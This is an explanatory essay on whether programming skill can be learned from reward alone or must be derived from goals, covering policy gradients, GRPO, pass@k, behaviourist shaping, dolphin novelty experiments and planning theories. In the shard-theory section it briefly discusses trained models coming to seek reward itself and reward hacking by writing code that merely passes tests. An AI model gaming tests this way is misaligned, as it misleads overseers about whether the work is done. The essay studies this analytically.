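# Can programming be learned from reinforcement alone, or must it be derived from abstract goals?

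## What the question asks

Programming is the writing of instructions exact enough for a machine to carry out. Attempts to automate it, known as program synthesis, go back to the 1960s. They aim to produce programs that meet a specification, which is any statement of what a program must do, whether in words, examples or tests. Language models now do this best. They are neural networks that first learn to predict human text and code and are then trained further by reward. Researchers disagree about where the skill comes from and whether a learner could get it from reward alone. The puzzle is how reward, which acts on what a learner has just done, could teach programming, when much of a programmer's work consists of long sequences of steps that nobody has taken in that order before.

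*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on a set of 164 problems called HumanEval. One small problem from the set shows the difficulty. The program, which can be written in one line of Python, takes a list of whole numbers and must return the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. Positions count from zero, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12, because 5 and 7 are at positions 0 and 2.

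The learner could produce that line by combining parts it already knows. Suppose that on earlier tasks it earned rewards for looping over a list, for testing whether a number is odd, for keeping only the items that pass a test, and for adding up a list. Those rewards made each habit more probable, and the wording of the new task makes all of them probable at once. If the habits are probable enough and fit together, the learner will combine them, even though nobody has rewarded the combination before.

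The other route starts from the result. The program must return a total, so it has to add something up. What it adds depends on two conditions, one of which concerns position. Looping over the numbers would lose track of position, so the loop has to run over positions and look up the number at each. Every step follows from what the program must do, and a learner could take it without having been rewarded for that step before.

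Both routes can end in the same line, character for character, so a correct program is weak evidence about how the learner found it.

### Why programming is a hard case

It is difficult to make sure that test problems are new to a model. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main public store of source code, where more than ten repositories already held solutions to problems from one competition site. They add that writing a problem by hand does not guarantee that it is new.

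Length is another difficulty. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats each token as one action. The number of possible sequences is then the size of the vocabulary raised to the power of the length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a very short program of 50 tokens is one of 10^250 possible strings, which is far too many for blind search.

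Programs must also be exact. A writer who gets each token right 99% of the time will produce 500 correct tokens in a row only about 0.7% of the time. This figure understates the chance of writing a correct program, because it assumes a single right answer and most tasks have an enormous number. The program above could use a loop with a running total, step through every second position, or filter twice. But the right answers don't cluster around any one text. When Chen and colleagues scored Codex's programs by their textual similarity to a reference solution, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones, so the only fair way to check the programs was to run them.

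Programming is creative in a fairly modest sense. The programmer starts from an abstract goal, which describes what is wanted but not the actions that would achieve it. They then have to produce one of many acceptable sequences of actions, most of which nobody has written down.

### Pretraining and reinforcement

In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a stretch of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over billions of tokens. Pretraining involves no task or reward. Codex continued this kind of training on 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public repositories. Without any reinforcement, it solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each, while general GPT models without the extra training on code solved almost none.

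Reinforcement changes a learner's policy so that whatever preceded a reward becomes more probable. The policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions, given as probabilities. For a language model, it is the probability of each next token. The base model is the model before the reinforcement under study begins. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, repeats Yann LeCun's comparison of machine learning to a cake, in which learning from raw data is the bulk and reinforcement is the cherry on top. Lambert thinks the comparison still fits, at least by the amount of computation each uses.

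The usual method for language models is the policy gradient, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out in general form. In words: after each action, find the change of weights that would make that action more probable, and move in that direction by an amount proportional to how far the reward exceeded some baseline. If the reward fell short of the baseline, move the other way. In symbols:

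Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, α for the size of the step, r for the reward and b for the baseline. The last factor is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of action a in situation s under the policy π. Williams proved that the average of such updates never points away from higher expected reward. The theorem does not establish how long improvement takes or how high the expected reward gets.

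Williams's simplest case has two actions, A and B, rewards of 0 or 1, and a baseline of zero. The learner picks A with probability p. Rewarding A raises p by α(1 − p), rewarding B lowers it by αp, and an unrewarded action leaves it unchanged. With p = 0.1 and α = 0.1, one reward for A raises p to 0.19. The learner searches only through the randomness of its own choices, so if p is zero, it never tries A and can never be rewarded for it.

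Unlike this toy, which has one weight for one choice, a language model uses the same billions of weights for every task, so a reward for one program also shifts the probabilities of programs it has never tried. Lambert reports that the gains from such training carry over to questions the model has not seen and to some new domains. The dispute is mostly about how far these gains carry over.

### Rewarding a whole program

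In the course lecture *Program Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Solar-Lezama (2022) gives a simple way to treat writing a program as a reinforcement learning problem. The states are unfinished programs, and each action extends the program a little. Only a finished program receives a reward or a penalty.

For language models, the reward at the end is often a verifiable reward, which is computed by a check such as running a program's tests. Lambert's example is a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Three tests compare its output with known values, and the reward is 1 if all three pass and 0 if any fails. Some set-ups instead give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

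A single reward therefore has to guide hundreds or thousands of actions. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the policy-gradient rule multiplies every term of that sum by the same reward. Williams had already described this version of the rule for tasks where the reward comes only at the end. When a program succeeds, the rule reinforces its pointless lines as much as the lines that made it work. It also makes good lines less likely when a program fails because of one wrong character. The rule distinguishes good lines from bad ones only on average over many attempts, because good lines appear more often in successes than in failures.

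There remains the baseline. Common practice had been to train a second network, about as large as the first, to estimate it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation, usually shortened to GRPO: have the model attempt the same task several times, and judge each attempt against the others. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

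Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. The advantage takes the place of (r − b) in the rule above, for every token of the attempt. The full method also limits how far one update can move a probability, and usually adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose one of 16 attempts at a task succeeds. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, about +3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. With eight successes the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a rare success gets a much stronger push than a common one. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) gives the general formula for a success's advantage, √((1 − p)/p), where p is the fraction of the group that succeeds. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact numbers depend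 on how the standard deviation is calculated. Using G − 1 instead of the group size G as the divisor in that calculation turns +3.87 into +3.75. Some versions of the method don't divide by the standard deviation at all. According to Lambert, dividing by it creates a bias by giving extra weight to tasks on which almost every attempt succeeds or almost every attempt fails, but a task with one success in 16 may be just the one worth learning from.

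If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task, however close one of the attempts came. The same happens when all 16 succeed. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards both kinds of group and samples others until the batch is full. According to *VeriGate* (2026), keeping them can make the model worse on hard tasks, because the penalty for drifting from the reference copy still applies when the rewards have no effect. On Beliaev's hard mathematics problems, ordinary group-relative training left about 65% without a single success in 16 attempts. The model learned more from these problems when Beliaev supplied the opening of a worked solution and withdrew that help later in training, so the missing information came from outside the model's own attempts.

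The model may still learn a task in this state. Because all tasks share the same weights, successes on other tasks may raise the model's chance of solving this one until an attempt in some later group succeeds. Whether that happens for programs far harder than the base model can write is an empirical question.

### Counting attempts

The standard measure of reach is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

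pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

since (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k fail. Chen and colleagues give single-attempt rates for three HumanEval problems, and two of them make the point well. Codex solved the odd-numbers task with probability 0.17. Another task, to undo a simple scrambling in which the letters of a text rotate in groups of three, it solved with probability 0.005. Putting those rates into the formula beside two rounder ones gives:

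| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 16 | At least one success in 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (odd numbers) | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 72% |
| 0.005 (unscrambling) | 8% | 47% |
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 1.3% |

A group of 16 attempts would nearly always contain something to reinforce on the odd-numbers task, but on the unscrambling task it would contain nothing to reinforce more than nine times in ten. If the chance of success is one in ten thousand, it takes about 6,900 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. An experimenter who sees no success in 128 attempts therefore can't conclude that the model *cannot* write the program, because so few attempts don't distinguish a chance of 0.0001 from zero. That difference matters greatly for reinforcement, which can increase a chance of 0.0001.

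Experimenters have to estimate p from a limited number of samples, and putting that estimate straight into the formula gives a pass@k that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore drew 200 samples per problem, counted the correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random choice of k from the 200 would include at least one of them. A success rate averaged over many problems also shouldn't be read as the chance of success on each one. Codex's average rose from 28.8% with one attempt to 70.2% with 100. If every problem had the same 28.8% chance, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The roughly 30% left unsolved shows that the chances vary widely between problems, and that on some of them success is very rare or absent.

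### Readings of the question

"Reinforcement alone" has two meanings, and writers often switch between them. Reinforcement from scratch starts with a learner that has seen no human examples of the task, while reinforcement after pretraining starts with a language model that has already learned to predict human text and code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its first well-known reasoning model, credits "pure reinforcement learning" with the abilities of a version called R1-Zero. "Pure" here means that the model was not trained on human-written examples of reasoning between pretraining and reinforcement. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large pretrained model, and reinforcement raised its score on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. That is a big gain, but the model already produced plenty of correct answers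 to reinforce when training began, so we can infer very little from it about a learner that begins with random tokens. Imitation has come first even in classical program synthesis, which deals with much smaller problems. Solar-Lezama describes a 2019 system by Ellis, Nye and colleagues whose policy learned by imitation before it improved through reward.

"Generalising from abstract goals" is equally ambiguous. It can mean that the learner plans, choosing actions by working out their consequences and comparing these with a goal. It can also mean that the learner succeeds on kinds of task for which it never received a reward. A model might succeed on an unfamiliar kind of task without planning, by recombining old habits or because it once read something similar. A model that does plan may still fail if it works out the consequences wrongly. Held-out tasks can show whether a model succeeds on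 new kinds of task, but to establish that it plans, researchers have to look inside the network or find behaviour that only planning would explain.

The disagreement is over how the learner uses the task description. The description might serve as a cue that makes certain habits likely, or as a premise from which the learner works out what to write. A goal is always present, since a language model trained by reinforcement gets the task description as part of its input, and whoever wrote the tests had a goal in mind.

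There are three competing views. One is that reinforcement is enough, because rewarded behaviours can combine into long, exact sequences that nobody rewarded as wholes. Another is that a programmer must start from an abstract goal and work out new steps towards it. The third is that language models inherit the skill from human-written code, and reinforcement only selects from what they inherited. R1-Zero's gain is compatible with all three. A learner that came to program well without ever seeing human code would be strong evidence against the inheritance view, but it would not settle which of the other two is right, since it might have succeeded by combining habits or by learning to plan.

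## The case that reinforcement is enough

The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who began publishing on reward and animal behaviour in the 1930s, gave this view its classic form. A trainer can't reward an act that the animal never performs, so Skinner's method of shaping starts from something it already does. To teach a pigeon to turn in a full circle, the trainer first gives it food for any slight turn to the left. The pigeon then makes slight turns more often, and some go further than others. The trainer now rewards only the larger turns, and keeps raising the standard until the bird goes all the way round. To teach a longer sequence, the trainer links one act to the next. Finishing one step becomes the signal for the next, and because it regularly leads to food, it also becomes a reward in itself.

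Shaping can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to learn a task. Suppose a task has ten steps and an untrained animal gets each one right one time in ten. It will complete the task by chance about once in ten billion attempts. If the trainer rewards every step separately and the animal remembers what it has learned, each step takes about ten tries and the whole task about a hundred. But the trainer has to know which partial behaviours lead towards the finished one. Partial credit for passing some of a program's tests is a rough substitute for that knowledge, and sometimes a poor one, because a program that passes three of ten tests may need a complete rewrite to pass the rest.

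Skinner's successors extended the account to creativity. Kubina, Morrison and Lee (2006), in *Behavior Analytic Contributions to the Study of Creativity*, describe a selectionist approach in which behaviour varies and its consequences select among the variants. They list sources of new behaviour that include imitation, instructions, variability and the interconnection of repertoires, which means combining skills learned separately. Programming would need a great deal of such combining, which Epstein and colleagues tested on pigeons. Epstein (1986), in *Bringing Cognition and Creativity into Behavioral Laboratory*, treats creativity as a judgement that a community passes on behaviour. Many people appeal to creativity to explain how Francis Scott Key composed "The Star-Spangled Banner", because the causes are hard to trace, but nobody does so to explain why people can sing it, because we know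 they learned it as children. A behaviourist could argue that an ingenious program, too, may look creative only because we don't know the history of rewards behind it.

### Rewarding only what is new

Shaping produces what the trainer had in mind, so it is little help when the task calls for something nobody has thought of. Karen Pryor, Richard Haag and Joseph O'Reilly tried to overcome this limit in an experiment with rough-toothed dolphins, reported in 1969 as *The Creative Porpoise*. *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (Pryor and Chase, 2014) traces the idea to public shows at Sea Life Park in Hawaii, where trainers demonstrated the first step in teaching a new behaviour. They blew a whistle the moment the dolphin did what they wanted, then gave it a fish. There were four shows a day, and each needed a new behaviour. A female called Malia began to supply these herself. She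 coasted across the tank on her back with her tail in the air, leapt upside down, and drew lines in the silt on the bottom with her dorsal fin.

The researchers then repeated the procedure with Hou, a young female with no experience of experiments. Three observers watched each session, and a movement counted as novel if it was not part of the animal's normal swimming. The trainers planned to reward a new kind of act in every session, but sometimes had to reward old acts again to keep Hou responding. On the 16th day her behaviour changed abruptly. She performed a mid-air flip 44 times, mixed in with acts that had earned fish before and three others that nobody had seen her do. The trainers stopped after 33 sessions because her movements had become too complex for them to tell apart and describe.

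Kuczaj and Eskelinen quote Pryor's rule that "only things which have not been previously reinforced are reinforceable". Under that rule, Malia got no fish for repeating a successful movement, so the learning can't have consisted only of particular movements becoming more likely. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson thought that Malia had learned something about the situation itself. According to Guddemi (2023), Bateson saw "newness" as a class of behaviour, more abstract than any single act. If Bateson was right, reward can teach something quite abstract.

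A simpler explanation is that animals behave more variably when a familiar reward stops coming. Early in training, Hou leapt and circled 25 times over twelve and a half minutes without getting a fish, then gave up and laid her head against the edge of the pool, which the trainer rewarded. Withholding the reward had produced the new act, and Hou needed no concept of newness to perform it. *The Creative Porpoise Revisited* (Holth, 2012) questions whether the 1969 report shows the reinforcement of novelty at all. Bateson's reading explains the burst on day 16 better than frustration alone does, but the evidence is a single burst in one animal.

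Pryor and Chase also describe a cleaner experiment, in which Manabe, Staddon and Cleaveland (1997) had a computer feed a budgerigar only when its call differed enough from its most recent ones, up to the last three. The birds altered and recombined calls they already had, except for one bird that met the requirement by pecking the wall. So reward can make a learner more variable, and a history of reward doesn't have to keep it to old habits. This still falls well short of programming, because a new program has to work as well as be different.

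### One reward, many abilities

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) go much further in *Reward is enough*, where they hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as helping an agent maximise reward as it acts in its environment. A squirrel rewarded for keeping its hunger down, for example, has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the places and mislead thieves. Maximising that one reward therefore requires perception, movement, planning, memory and social intelligence.

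Silver and colleagues think that almost any simple reward will produce a wide range of abilities if the environment is rich enough. This is a stronger claim than that an engineer can always induce an ability by writing a reward specially for it. In one of their examples, an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry stone, invent new machines or found a company. Programming fits this pattern, since a pebble collector in a world with computers would gain from software to run its machines.

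This argument is close to circular, because an agent that maximises its reward will do whatever maximising the reward takes. According to TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), the claim is so vague as to be almost meaningless, and its support is repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. That criticism seems fair for the hypothesis, but Silver and colleagues add a more substantive conjecture, that powerful agents learning by trial and error in complex environments will *in practice* develop these abilities. They do not guarantee how much experience this takes, and they accept that someone could construct environments where learning fails.

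Proponents' best evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi. Its reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that reward alone it learned openings, tactics and endgames that earlier researchers had tried to program separately, and it found new openings. A game is a long sequence of actions, so AlphaZero also shows that a single reward at the end can guide the learning of very long sequences.

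Silver and colleagues' position differs from Skinner's in two ways that matter for programming. Their agent can build and use internal state, so its response to a situation can depend on what it has remembered or worked out. It can also learn from signals other than reward, for instance by predicting what it will observe next and correcting its errors. Such learning is not reinforcement, so reward might be enough as an objective even if reinforcement were not enough as a learning mechanism.

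### Experience in place of human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people is unlikely to carry a learner far beyond what people know, and that the human data good enough to improve a strong model is running out. Data from a learner's own experience can improve as the learner does. They want rewards to be grounded, meaning that they measure an action's effects rather than depend on an expert's opinion of it beforehand. Programming suits this well because running a program shows whether it works on the cases tried, whereas an expert reading it may underrate an unfamiliar method.

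Silver and Sutton's example nearest to programming is AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, which writes mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more. Those proofs are long and exact, like programs, and the result is impressive. But AlphaProof did not learn from reinforcement alone, and we can't tell from these figures how far it would have got without the human proofs. Silver and Sutton also concede that the earlier generation of agents, which mastered games in simulators, never progressed to open-ended problems with less clearly defined rewards.

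Silver and Sutton have both kept to the position. In a lecture reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton showed a video of a baby examining its toys and argued that people generate new knowledge through experience, which language models trained on human text still could not do. The contrast is weaker for models that also train by running their own code, which Silver and Sutton count as a step towards experience. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it aims to build a learner with no pretraining. Such a learner would directly test the strong form of the view.

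Silver and Sutton still expect agents to plan, using a learned world model that predicts the consequences of actions. Engineers can design a system to plan, as they did with AlphaZero, which searched ahead through possible moves. Whether reinforcement could produce planning in a network that nobody designed to plan is a separate question.

### How reward could produce planning

The alignment researcher Alex Turner makes an argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that suggests reinforcement could be enough. Suppose a person rewards a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. A policy-gradient update strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish, moving towards it and grasping it, none of which has to represent the reward. In Turner's phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and what the trained agent pursues depends on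 which computations were strengthened. The robot may come to pursue tidy floors without trying to get the reward button pressed.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outscore trying to do the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking policy. Turner answers that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that reliably goes with reward, and that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. In a 2025 note on the turntrout site, Turner conceded that a pretrained language model may have thoughts about reward from the start, and that reinforcement may well strengthen them. The dispute matters a great deal for safety but less for the origin of programming skill, because on either account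 a learner can begin without a goal and acquire one through reinforcement.

Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, builds on this. A shard is a piece of decision-making that past rewards have strengthened and that becomes active in situations like those where it led to reward. Some shards are simple habits, but the update rule also allows a shard to work out the consequences of several actions and choose between them. If that computation leads to reward, the update strengthens it like any other.

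Suppose a learner begins a tenth of its attempts at writing a program by working out what the result must look like and reasoning backwards, and otherwise just starts writing. It succeeds 40% of the time with planning and 10% without, so its overall success rate is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 13%. If that is the baseline, attempts with planning score 0.27 above it on average, and attempts without planning score 0.03 below. The policy-gradient rule therefore makes planning more probable, although the reward depends only on whether the program passed its tests. Planning can also be rewarded on nearly every task, whereas a narrower habit such as summing lists is rewarded only on tasks that involve sums. Turner makes a similar point about thoughts of reward, which a broad range of training tasks could strengthen all at once.

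Planning involves comparing consequences with a goal, so reinforcement that strengthens a planner also strengthens whatever goal it was using. That goal might be to write a correct program, or only to write one that passes the tests, which makes reward hacking possible. Either way, training would have produced the goal.

The example is weakest in assuming that a tenth of attempts already included planning, because a learner that never planned would have had no planning to reinforce. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but corrected this in November 2022 as not true in general. An update changes many weights at once, so the resulting network may compute something new. Planning could then develop gradually, from looking one step ahead to looking two, as long as each extension increased reward. This is plausible but speculative, and evidence about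 planning has to come from trained networks. Turner has also become less attached to predicting which shards will form, and now expects the most important systems to be language models with tools and supporting software around them.

### Finding the first success

Reward explains why a successful behaviour becomes common, but not how it first occurred. Williams's two-action learner, for example, never earns a reward for an action it never tries. The researcher Oliver Sourbut points out in the discussion under Turner's essay that an untried action can still become more probable as a side effect of generalisation.

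A thousand random programs will probably all fail, which leaves no success to reinforce. AlphaZero didn't have this problem in Go because it learned by playing against itself. Every game of Go has a winner, so even two players moving at random produce a success.

Defenders of the view reply that a trainer can shape the behaviour by setting easier tasks first. They add that success on some programs can raise the chance of success on others, which is the generalisation Sourbut allows for, and that a learner can be rewarded for varying what it does, as the budgerigars were. These replies hold as long as a learner that has mastered the earlier tasks can occasionally solve the next one. Whether programming offers such a sequence of tasks all the way from random characters to large systems is an open empirical question, and the general argument for reward can't settle it.

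Silver and colleagues also reply that some knowledge must come before experience. A newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it has any chance to learn about lions. They attribute such knowledge to evolution in animals and to design in machines. One could likewise treat what a language model learns in pretraining as its inborn knowledge. But this gives up most of what separates the reinforcement view from the inheritance view, which also holds that the skill was there before the rewards began.

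### Would any environment reward the design of a learner?

In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Samuel Alexander raises a different objection. People can design reinforcement learning agents, so a system with general intelligence should be able to as well. If reward is enough for everything people can do, some environment must reward an agent for designing such agents, and Alexander doubts that we know of one. The agent would do this by writing code, so the objection is about a hard case of programming.

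Alexander sketches what the environment might look like. A parent agent has to write a child agent in a set number of keystrokes, and its reward is a score for how good the child is. Without the fixed number of keystrokes, the parent could collect quick rewards by writing trivial children. The parent must also prove that the child is a genuine agent, because some programs run for ever and no general procedure can detect them all. The main gap is how to score the child. Legg and Hutter's measure of an agent's general ability is the best known, but no computer can calculate it, and it's unclear whether the existing approximations measure the right thing.

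The pebble collector suggests an answer. An agent that wanted more pebbles could build a learning machine to find them, so even a plain reward can favour the design of learners. Alexander anticipates this and asks how we could know that the agent would need to design a learner, when it might find another way to get pebbles. But designing a learner only has to earn more reward than the alternatives the agent can find, even if it isn't the only way to succeed. People design learning systems for much the same reason. A direct reward is also easier to arrange than Alexander's search for a universal measure suggests, because the environment could score each child on a varied set of tasks.

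That deals with the incentive, but the first success remains a problem. In Alexander's illustration, the parent types nonsense for many turns and then produces its first valid answer "by dumb luck", in 107 keystrokes. That is far too long for blind search, even if a great many strings of that length were valid. The agent would already have to be able to write simple programs and proofs, so the objection depends on whether skill at writing rewarded programs transfers to a kind of program that has never been rewarded.

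### What would count against the view

No failure could refute the general hypothesis, since it sets no limit on time or experience and defenders can always ask for a richer environment. Narrower claims about programming are easier to test. If a learner starting from scratch, with plenty of computation and a well-graded series of tasks, stalled at short programs and then improved again after being given a modest amount of human code, that would be strong evidence that reward is not enough in practice. It would also count against the view if a learner mastered two skills separately but could combine them no more often than before, because the view's account of long programs depends on such combinations.

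If planning appeared during reinforcement in a network that had shown no sign of it before, that would support shard theory's account. If the base model already planned just as well and reinforcement only made it plan more often, pretraining would deserve most of the credit. AlphaProof can't be used to distinguish these possibilities, because it trained on both human proofs and a hundred million of its own. Retraining the same system without the 100,000 human proofs would be more informative.

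## The case that programming must start from goals

The opposing view is that a programmer must start with an abstract goal and can check each new step against that goal. Psychologists made similar arguments about movement and speech well before anyone applied them to code.

### The problem of order

American behaviourists of the early twentieth century explained a sequence of movements as a chain of reflexes, in which the sensation from one movement triggers the next. Karl Lashley, a neurophysiologist at Harvard, rejected this account in 1951. *The problem of serial order in behavior* (Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues, 2007) summarises the evidence against it. People can continue a movement without any sensation from it. Some sequences run too fast for each movement to wait for a signal from the one before. Slips show that people have prepared later actions in advance. Later studies of slips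 of the tongue found that nouns usually swap with nouns and verbs with verbs, which would be odd if each word triggered the next.

Lashley concluded that people control sequences with hierarchical plans, in which larger units contain smaller ones. One of Lashley's examples is a sentence in which the same sound stands for "wright", "right", "rite" and "write". The sound can't determine what comes next, because that depends on its place in the sentence. Code has many such cases. In several languages a closing brace can end a loop, a condition or a whole function, and the programmer has to know which before writing the next line. Terrace (2010), in *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior*, points out that people catch balls thrown at many different distances and angles, although nobody could practise the separate steps of every catch.

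This is strong evidence against reflex chains but much weaker evidence against reinforcement as engineers use it. A language model chooses each token based on the task description and everything it has written so far, so it can keep track of which braces are open. Lashley's evidence also concerns the hierarchy in a practised performer's head and gives little indication of how it got there, so reward might have built it.

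People also don't seem to make each plan from scratch. Jax and Rosenbaum had volunteers move a marker from the centre of a display to a target, sometimes with an obstacle in the way. After a trial with an obstacle, the volunteers often made a detour on the next one, although the path was clear and the target was in a different direction. Rosenbaum and colleagues infer that people plan a movement by taking the one they just made and changing the parts that need to differ. Programmers do something similar when they copy an old function and alter it, and a theory of programming that starts only from goals would miss this.

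### New sentences and new programs

The linguist Noam Chomsky extended the attack from performance to learning in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959). He accepted that shaping can quickly produce rather complex behaviour in rats and pigeons, but argued that Skinner's terms lose their meaning outside the laboratory. Someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch", which Skinner attributed to subtle properties of the painting. If the person had said "Clashes with the wallpaper", Skinner could only have pointed to some other property. We can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, so the theory can't predict what anyone will say.

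Chomsky also argues that practice may explain why a student answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but not how the same student makes a sensible guess at a question they have never heard, or proves a new theorem. Writing a program for a new specification is the same kind of task.

Chomsky also doubted that speakers recognise new sentences by their resemblance to familiar ones. "Friendly young dogs seem harmless" and "furiously sleep ideas green colorless" have the same grammatical frame, but only the first is a sentence. He concluded that speakers have internalised a grammar and recognise a new sentence because the grammar's rules generate it. This closely parallels programming languages, each of which has an explicit grammar that accepts valid programs however little they resemble earlier ones.

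Chomsky wrote that "talk of generalization in this case is entirely pointless and empty." The complaint is fair against anyone who offers generalisation as an explanation, and the reinforcement view relies heavily on generalisation between tasks. But researchers can now measure how far a trained network generalises by testing it on tasks excluded from its training. Nobody could run such a test on a speaker's whole history in 1959.

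Language models have also weakened Chomsky's positive conclusion that people are specially designed to acquire grammar, which he inferred from how quickly children learn to talk. Although the models need far more text than a child hears, they learn to write grammatical sentences by predicting text, without anyone building a grammar into them. Their success helps the inheritance view more than the reinforcement view, because they learn grammar before they receive any reward.

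### Plans in place of chains

If chains of responses can't explain ordered behaviour, something else must. *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960) by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, begins with the Image, the book's term for an internal model of the world. The book's other main idea is the Plan, a hierarchy of instructions that controls the order in which a person does things. Miller, Galanter and Pribram took this idea from computing, and thought a Plan does for a person what a program does for a computer.

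*Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (Miller, Galanter and Pribram, 1960) treats a loop of testing and acting as the basic unit of behavior. Someone hammering a nail checks whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes if it isn't, and checks again. The person doesn't have to learn how many blows a nail takes, because the test determines when to stop. Each blow can contain smaller loops for raising and lowering the hammer. Programmers work similarly when they run a program, compare its output with what they wanted, edit it and run it again.

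Rosenbaum and colleagues give some evidence that people store sequences in this compact form. People easily learn the series 123, 234, 345, 456, which a short program with one loop inside another can generate, but find it hard to learn a random series of the same length. Some critics object that an inner program would need a little person in the head to write it. Rosenbaum and colleagues reply that a plan is a memory for what is to come, and no more mysterious than a memory of what has happened. *Parallel Models of Serial Behaviour* (1995) describes how a system might do without the little person. In its models, several responses are active at once, and competition among them produces an ordered sequence.

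### Working back from the result

In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, turned planning into a procedure that a computer could run. Their General Problem Solver used means-ends analysis, which compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an operation that reduces it. If the operation can't run yet because something it needs is missing, getting that thing becomes a new goal, and the procedure repeats for that goal.

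Suppose a program must return the most frequent word in a text. The programmer starts with the text and a library of familiar operations, and reasons as follows:

| Goal | Operation that would achieve it | What the operation needs |
|---|---|---|
| The most frequent word | Pick the entry with the highest count | A table of words and counts |
| A table of words and counts | Count equal items in a list | A list of words |
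| A list of words | Split a text at its spaces | A text, which the programmer has |

The finished program runs these operations in reverse order. It splits the text, counts the words and picks the highest count. When the programmer tries it, they may notice that it counts "The" and "the" separately. This is a new difference between the result and the goal, and converting the text to lower case removes it.

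A library of 100 operations allows a million three-step programs. If only about five operations are relevant to each difference between the current state and the goal, the programmer has at most about 125 programs to consider (5 × 5 × 5). The programmer can consider a combination of operations even if it has never been rewarded before.

But the programmer must already know which operations reduce which differences. Newell and Simon supplied that knowledge by hand. *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) describes goal-seeking systems as depending on associations between changes in the world and the actions that cause them. Reinforcement is quite a good way to form such associations. A learner that has often been rewarded for splitting text when it needed a list of words has acquired one line of the table above. Means-ends analysis therefore explains how a programmer could combine known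 operations in a new way, but not where the knowledge of each operation came from.

The method also has trouble when reaching the goal requires moving away from it for a while. Programmers often take apart and reorganise working code before adding a feature. Halfway through, the program passes fewer tests than it did at the start, so by any simple measure of difference it is further from the goal. A planner has to look several steps ahead to see that the reorganisation is progress.

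### How programmers actually work

Studies of programmers give the goal view only partial support. In 1984 Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich published experiments in which novices and more advanced programmers filled in a missing piece of a short program. One program read numbers and compared each with a variable called "max". In the ordinary version, "max" started at zero, the program found the largest number, and the missing comparison was "greater than". In the altered version, "max" started at a million, so the program made sense only if it found the smallest number, and the right answer was "less than". The advanced programmers did much better than the novices on ordinary programs but lost most of their advantage on altered ones.

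Soloway and Ehrlich explained the result by saying that experts know many "programming plans", stereotyped fragments such as a loop that keeps a running total. Despite the name, these are closer to habits than to plans in Lashley's sense. An expert who derived every line from what the program had to do would have noticed the million. But the participants did not know what the program was meant to compute, so the experiment can't show how they would have reasoned from a stated goal.

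In a 1990 study, Raymonde Guindon did give experienced software designers a goal. They thought aloud as they designed the control software for the lifts in a building. Textbooks of the time recommended working from the top down, settling the overall structure before refining each part. The designers did some of this, but they also switched back and forth between the overall design and its details. While working on a detail, a designer would imagine passengers using the lifts, realise that the brief had left something out, and go back to revise the overall design. Guindon attributed much of this switching to how vague the problem was at the start.

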